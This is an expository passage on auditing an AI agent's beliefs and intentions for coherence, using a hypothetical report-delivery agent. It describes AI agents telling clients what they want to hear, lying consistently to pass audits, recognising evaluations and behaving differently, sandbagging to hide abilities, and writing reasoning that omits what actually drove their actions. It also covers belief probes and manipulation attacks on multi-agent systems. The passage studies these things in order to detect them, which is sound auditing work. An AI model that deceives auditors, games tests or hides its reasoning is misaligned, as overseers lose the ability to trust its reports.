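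This calculation assumes that careless answers are spread evenly across the histories. If the agent wavers a lot in a few histories and hardly at all in the rest, noise could explain more of the contradictions. But it can't be expected to explain more than 8 + 6 = 14 of them, because an answer changes between repeats at least as often as a single answer departs from the most common one. That would still leave an excess of 20 points.

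With 100 histories, the estimate of 27 points has a margin of error of roughly ten points. If only 12 pairs had contained a contradiction, the excess would have been five points with a margin of about seven, and the auditor would have needed more histories before claiming to have found anything.

Repeating a question can't reveal a misunderstanding that recurs every time. To check for one, the auditor can rerun all the conversations with the outage removed from the histories. A coherent agent should now intend to send the report and have no reason to think it won't go out. If 20 of the 100 pairs still contain a contradiction, the wording of the questions probably caused many of the original 34.

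The auditor can also start a fifth conversation from each history, ask no questions, and let the agent work in a simulated office until Friday. If the agent tells the client on Wednesday that the report will be late, it is acting on what it learned about the outage, even if it answered "yes" in conversation A.

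## What a passed or failed test shows, and whether model internals add to it

The protocol for the Friday report ends with a conversation in which the auditor asks nothing and watches the agent work until Friday. Apart from one axiom that no model satisfies as stated, no record of acts can break the rules that Rao and Georgeff proposed for beliefs, goals and intentions. An auditor therefore can't test those rules from such records alone, even though acts are harder to fake than answers.

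### Why acts alone can't show incoherence

Suppose the agent drafts the report on Wednesday, emails it despite having heard that the server is down, and spends Thursday sorting old invoices after the message bounces. We can describe this agent as coherent by defining a world w, a time tree without branches in which exactly these events occur, and making w the only world in B, G and I at every moment. The agent then believes, wants and intends everything that happens, including the bounce.

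In this model, BEL p, GOAL p and INTEND p are each true exactly when p is true, because there is no other world to check. We can therefore replace all three with p, and seven of the eight axioms become trivial:

- AI1 and AI2, which link intentions to goals and goals to beliefs, become α → α.
- AI3, which links intentions to acts, becomes does(e) → does(e).
- AI4, AI5 and AI6, which concern attitudes about attitudes, become p → p.
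- AI7, which makes the agent notice every event, becomes done(e) → done(e).

The frame conditions also hold. B, G and I are never empty, and strong realism is satisfied because Rao and Georgeff count every tree as a sub-world of itself.

AI8 requires the agent to drop every intention eventually, but the agent can't drop its intentions toward logical truths. If we restrict AI8 to single actions, the agent only has to avoid repeating one action forever. The auditor's record stops on Friday, so we can continue w after Friday in any way that meets this requirement. The agent even counts as blindly committed, because whenever p is going to happen, it intends p until p happens.

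Nobody would seriously describe the agent this way. An interpretationist would object that the description predicts nothing, since the auditor can write down the agent's beliefs only after seeing what it does. The auditor could also insist that an agent can't believe what it had no way of learning, such as the exact minute at which a message would bounce. These are good reasons to reject the model, but they add assumptions about the agent's mind that don't come from the axioms. Yamin and colleagues had to restrict utility functions for a similar reason.

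An agent's statements about its attitudes reveal a contradiction only if the auditor assumes that the agent has the intentions and beliefs it states. Suppose the agent says that it intends to send a report by Friday and that the report won't go out by Friday. If it has both attitudes, they conflict, because the intention can't be fulfilled if the belief is true. But saying these things is also an act, so the auditor could instead describe a consistent agent that believed, wanted and intended that it would say them. A failed test is therefore evidence that something is wrong with the agent's attitudes, with this way of reading its answers, or with the assumption that it held both attitudes at once.

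### What else could explain a failure

The axioms apply to attitudes an agent holds at one moment, but the two answers the auditor compares come from separate conversations. The agent may have reasoned differently in each and never held both attitudes at once.

The protocol repeats each question, which measures how much the agent's deliberation varies by chance but not how the question affects it. If a question about intentions always leads the agent to think about its promise, and a question about the outcome always leads it to think about the server, it will answer each question the same way every time, but its answers to the two questions will still contradict each other.

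Smolin and Wilder drew several answers from the same piece of reasoning, and an auditor could adapt their experiment as a control. The auditor could first have the agent think through where the report stands. The auditor would then copy the conversation and ask about the plan in one copy and the outcome in the other, allowing no further reasoning.

Suppose that contradictions then fall from 34 in 100 to 9 in 100. Most of the original ones probably arose because the two questions led to different trains of thought. The nine that remain are better evidence of a conflict at one moment, once the auditor has allowed for careless answers. But this control is lenient, because if the shared reasoning includes "so the report will be late", the agent can stay consistent by reading its own text.

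Whether separate deliberation excuses the agent depends on what the auditor is testing. Smolin and Wilder distinguish a model, defined by its weights, from an *instance*, which is the model together with a particular text. Every instance might be coherent, but a client who deals with a new one each morning could receive plans that don't fit the forecasts. The client can reasonably call the service unreliable even though no instance has violated an axiom.

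The table lists a control for each rival explanation:

| Explanation | What happened to the report agent | Control | Sign that this was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate deliberation | The two questions made it think about different things. | Ask both after one shared piece of reasoning. | Most contradictions disappear. |
| Changed evidence | It stated its plan before hearing about the outage. | Give both conversations the same history, including dates and tool results. | The contradictions disappear. |
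| Ambiguity | It took "intend" to mean "hope". | Use several wordings, and ask what would count as sending the report. | The contradictions depend on the wording. |
| Sampling noise | It answered carelessly. | Repeat each question in fresh conversations. | Contradictions are no more common than the repeats predict. |
| Insincerity | It said "Friday" to please the client. | Vary what it gains by saying "Friday". | Its answers change with the gain, but its work doesn't. |

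To test for insincerity, the auditor could write two versions of each history, with the same outage in both. In one, the client will cancel the order unless it hears "Friday", and in the other, the client doesn't mind waiting. If the agent claims to have the plan more often when the order is at stake, but does the same work either way, its answers probably reflect what the client wants to hear. This test would miss an agent that lies whatever the stakes.

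An auditor who writes the histories can easily rule out changed evidence, but this is harder with records of real work. Even an agent that changed its mind for no reason might not be irrational. The usual rule for belief change is *conditionalization*, which says that on learning E, an agent's new probability for p should equal its old probability for p given E. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that fewer philosophers accept requirements across time, like this one, than requirements at a single time. They cite Pettigrew's view that there are good arguments for planning to conditionalize, but none showing that an agent is irrational if it doesn't follow the plan.

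No control isolates incoherence, so the auditor has to infer it by ruling out other explanations, and the inference may be wrong if the list of alternatives is incomplete. The evidence would be stronger if the agent acted in conflicting ways. For example, it might turn down other work to keep Friday free for the delivery while also writing to the client to apologize for the delay. But an agent that was hedging might do the same.

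### What a pass leaves open

Suppose the agent has decided never to send the report, but tells the auditor that it intends to send it by Friday, that the courier has confirmed and that the report will arrive on time. These answers are consistent with one another. To lie coherently, the agent only has to answer as some coherent agent would.

Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models answer more consistently, and the same ability should help a model keep a false story consistent. As models improve, passes will probably become more common and provide less evidence of sincerity.

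A model may also answer differently because it recognizes a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from ordinary use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 of them from evaluations, and asked each model several questions about each transcript, such as whether it served a real need. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The *AUROC* is the chance that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random transcript of ordinary use, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models achieved between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

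These figures measure how well a model can recognize a test when asked, not how often it does so unprompted or whether it then behaves differently. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. But this assumes the models answer honestly. A model could hide the ability by deliberately answering badly, so the measurement has the same weakness as the audit.

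Other evidence suggests that recognition does affect behavior. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which suppressing or amplifying a model's internal signs of recognizing a test changed its safety-related behavior. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it suspected a test.

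The Friday protocol would be easy to recognize as a test, because it presents 100 similar histories that each end in a multiple-choice question. An agent that recognized it might answer more carefully than usual, or carelessly because no real client is waiting, so it isn't obvious in advance which way the results would be skewed.

The auditor can make the histories more natural by taking them from the agent's own work. Records from a different agent may seem less natural. Li and colleagues found that every model rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained even when another model rewrote the last nine messages.

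The auditor can also ask the agent, in separate conversations, how much each history looks like a test. If the agent contradicts itself as rarely in the histories that look least like tests as in those that look most like tests, it is less likely to have passed because it recognized the test. This check also depends on the agent's honesty, unless the auditor has people rate the histories instead.

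### How a probe for belief works

Reading a model's internal states might avoid both problems. An auditor who could read the agent's belief about the server as it stated its plan wouldn't need a second conversation or have to trust what the agent said. But the auditor would need access to the weights, which companies don't usually give outsiders.

Researchers look for beliefs with *probes*, small programs that predict something about a model from its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A simple probe for belief takes four steps:

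1. Collect statements whose truth is settled, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy", and label each true or false.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at the last word in one layer. These form a vector **a**, usually with thousands of entries.
3. Average the vectors for the true statements and subtract the average for the false ones. The result is a direction **v**.
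4. Score a new statement by the product **a** · **v**. A high score suggests that the model represents the statement as true.

Suppose the vectors had only two entries, with an average of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then **v** is (2, 0), and the two averages score 6 and 2. If the activations for "the server is down" are (2.5, 4), the statement scores 5. This is closer to 6 than to 2, so the probe classifies the statement as something the model believes.

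The score may reflect something other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it gives compatible answers for a statement, its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other statements.
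- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine what to write.

Accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth, because many other properties coincide with truth on any convenient set of examples. A probe trained on well-known facts might detect what most people accept or what is easy to look up. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took a probe that was right more than 80% of the time about common facts and tested it on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when they trained it on some other negated sentences.

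Coherence also doesn't guarantee that a probe has found the model's own beliefs. Burns and others trained a probe, without labels, to find a direction that gave opposite answers for a statement and its negation. But what most people believe is also roughly coherent, so this method can find that instead. Herrmann and Levinstein also note some evidence that models don't represent truth uniformly. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth can differ between plain and negated statements about the same cities.

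Testing whether a model uses a representation requires intervening on that representation. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a buyer who wants to save money asks a model to choose between record players that cost $50 and $75. The model recommends the cheaper one. A researcher then shifts the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" toward falsehood. If the model now recommends the $75 player because it is "cheaper", it was apparently using that representation.

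If a representation has to be coherent to count as a belief, an auditor who finds a badly incoherent one may conclude that the probe has failed when the agent's beliefs actually conflict. But this coherence standard covers only how beliefs fit with one another, so a representation could meet it and still conflict with what the agent intends.

### What recent probes have found

Heidari and colleagues used the method to look for a model's belief that it is being tested, which matters to auditors. They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator", then tested it on ordinary conversations and questions from an honesty test. In all six open-weight models, the probe at the best layer separated the conversations from the test questions with an AUROC above 0.7.

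The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge model found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test. The probe's score for a prompt was also a weak predictor of whether the model would mention a test in its answer. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction predicted these mentions better than the probe did.

The results fit two explanations. Models may often recognize a test without saying so, in which case an auditor who relied on what they say would miss most cases. Or the probe may have detected something else, such as the style of the questions, since honesty tests don't read like ordinary conversations.

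Heidari and colleagues also shifted some models' activations toward the "evaluator" side while the models were writing. This raised the average score for how openly a model mentioned being tested by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction therefore affects what models write, but this doesn't quite meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, because strengthening the idea of an evaluator could make a model write about evaluators without making it believe that one is present. The studies that changed models' safety-related behavior come closer to meeting the standard, because a model that believed it was being tested would have reason to act differently.

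None of these probes detects intentions, which are harder to label than beliefs. Researchers can use settled facts as examples of belief, because a capable model presumably believes that Paris is in France. No similar list exists of things a model presumably intends. One could instruct a model to plan a delivery, but a probe trained on such cases might detect only that the text mentions a delivery. It would also have to distinguish intending the delivery from expecting or wanting it. Bratman's account suggests a way to test whether the agent uses the supposed intention as an intention. If a researcher suppresses it, the agent should stop looking for ways to make the delivery and become willing to accept work that conflicts with it.

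Yamin and colleagues object more generally that many probes need labels, which bring in information from outside the model. Suppose an investigator trains a probe to predict patients' diagnoses from the activations of a model that has read their symptoms, using the true diagnoses as labels. A powerful enough probe might learn to make the diagnosis itself. Its success would then show that the activations contain the symptoms, but not that the model has concluded anything from them.

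This objection is weaker for simple probes, which can't do much computation of their own, and for probes that work on subjects absent from their training data. An intervention that changes the model's decisions also weakens it, because it tests how the model uses the information. But the investigator still decides which examples count as cases of believing. Singh worried that a designer could make a program believe something just by labelling a variable, and a careless choice of training labels could do much the same.

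Even a good probe could mislead an auditor if incoherence is rare. Suppose an agent's belief and plan conflict in five of 100 histories, and the probe correctly classifies 90% of the conflicts and 90% of the coherent cases. On average, it will flag 4.5 real conflicts and 9.5 false ones, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong. The auditor could use the flags to choose which histories to examine more closely, but shouldn't treat each one as a confirmed conflict.

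### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. An auditor who finds the sentence "I can't send this by Friday, but I'll say that I will" there has strong evidence of insincerity. Not finding such a sentence is much weaker evidence of honesty, because models often leave out things that influenced their actions.

Researchers have tested this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. Reasoning models still seem to mention them more often than other models do. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment, limited to one kind of hint, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without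 reasoning training.

Another method is to change the reasoning itself. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), researchers deleted one step at a time and checked whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, the figure was between 74% and 88% on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. Low figures don't prove that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. If two steps mention the outage, deleting either one may not change the decision, even though the outage determined it.

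The difficulty of the task also matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. It also cites Boppana and others, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An auditor may therefore learn more from a model's reasoning about how to rearrange a week's deliveries than from its reasoning about a yes-or-no question that it could answer at once.

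The auditor can also test a stated reason. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent, describes a method that changes whichever factor the agent called decisive in its reasoning. Suppose the agent writes that it will use a courier because the mail server is down. The auditor reruns the history with a working server and no other changes. If the agent would otherwise prefer email but still books the courier, the outage probably wasn't its reason.

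### Keeping a record of belief updates

Developers could make an agent record its beliefs as they change, instead of recovering those beliefs themselves afterwards. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose such a system in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*. They use "belief" to mean a commitment that rests on evidence and guides later action, and they don't claim that language models have humanlike beliefs.

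Each belief in the record has a strength, a degree of uncertainty, a list of supporting evidence, and ratings for the reliability of its source and how open it is to manipulation. When a message arrives, a language model proposes a change. Ordinary software traces the evidence to its origin, so that three copies of one rumor don't count as three sources. The software then accepts, reduces or rejects the change, or holds it for further checks, and records the decision.

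The largest change that the system allows in a belief's strength is

η · Q · (1 − u) · (1 − r)

where η sets the overall scale, Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the agent's uncertainty about the claim and r is the risk that the message is manipulative. Suppose η is 1 and u is 0.4. An anonymous and pushy message that the server is working again, with a Q of 0.3 and an r of 0.5, can change the belief by at most 0.09. A notice on the server's official status page, with a Q of 0.9 and an r of 0, can change it by up to 0.54.

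The factor 1 − u seems backwards. It allows the smallest changes when the agent is most uncertain, which is usually when new evidence should move it most.

Li, Wang and colleagues tried a prototype on 1,013 deceptive requests that combined text and images. Without it, a model gave unsafe responses to 68% of them. With it, unsafe responses got through for 8% of the requests, and the prototype wrongly blocked 2.5% of harmless cases. A simpler check, in which a language model judged each case alone, let through only 4% but blocked 25% of the harmless cases. Another language model decided which responses were unsafe, and a second judge agreed with it 82% of the time.

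They also tried to manipulate an agent over four rounds. The unprotected agent accepted 74 of 240 unsafe updates, while the full system accepted none and still allowed all 219 harmless updates that the agent had approved. When they removed the checks for shared sources and for small changes that add up, the system again accepted 74. These checks clearly helped, but the attacks included the patterns that the checks look for, so other attacks might succeed more often.

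Besides blocking some updates by mistake, the system adds another component that can fail, and the language model may misread a message before any check begins. Li, Wang and colleagues leave measuring the checks' time and computation to future experiments. They also warn about privacy, because a system that rates how easily beliefs can be manipulated could build a profile of its users' weaknesses. They suggest keeping such ratings only briefly, limiting who can see them and letting users challenge them.

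For the report agent, a dated record would help settle whether it stated its plan before or after it learned of the outage. Like any explicit store of beliefs, the record could still omit a belief that guides the underlying model. It also would not contain intentions. Li, Wang and colleagues give an example from Werewolf in which one werewolf truthfully accuses another to win the other players' trust, and succeeds. A complete record of the accuser's beliefs would show that it knew its partner's role, but not why it made the accusation. To check the report agent's plans against its beliefs, the auditor would also need a record of when the agent adopted and dropped each plan.
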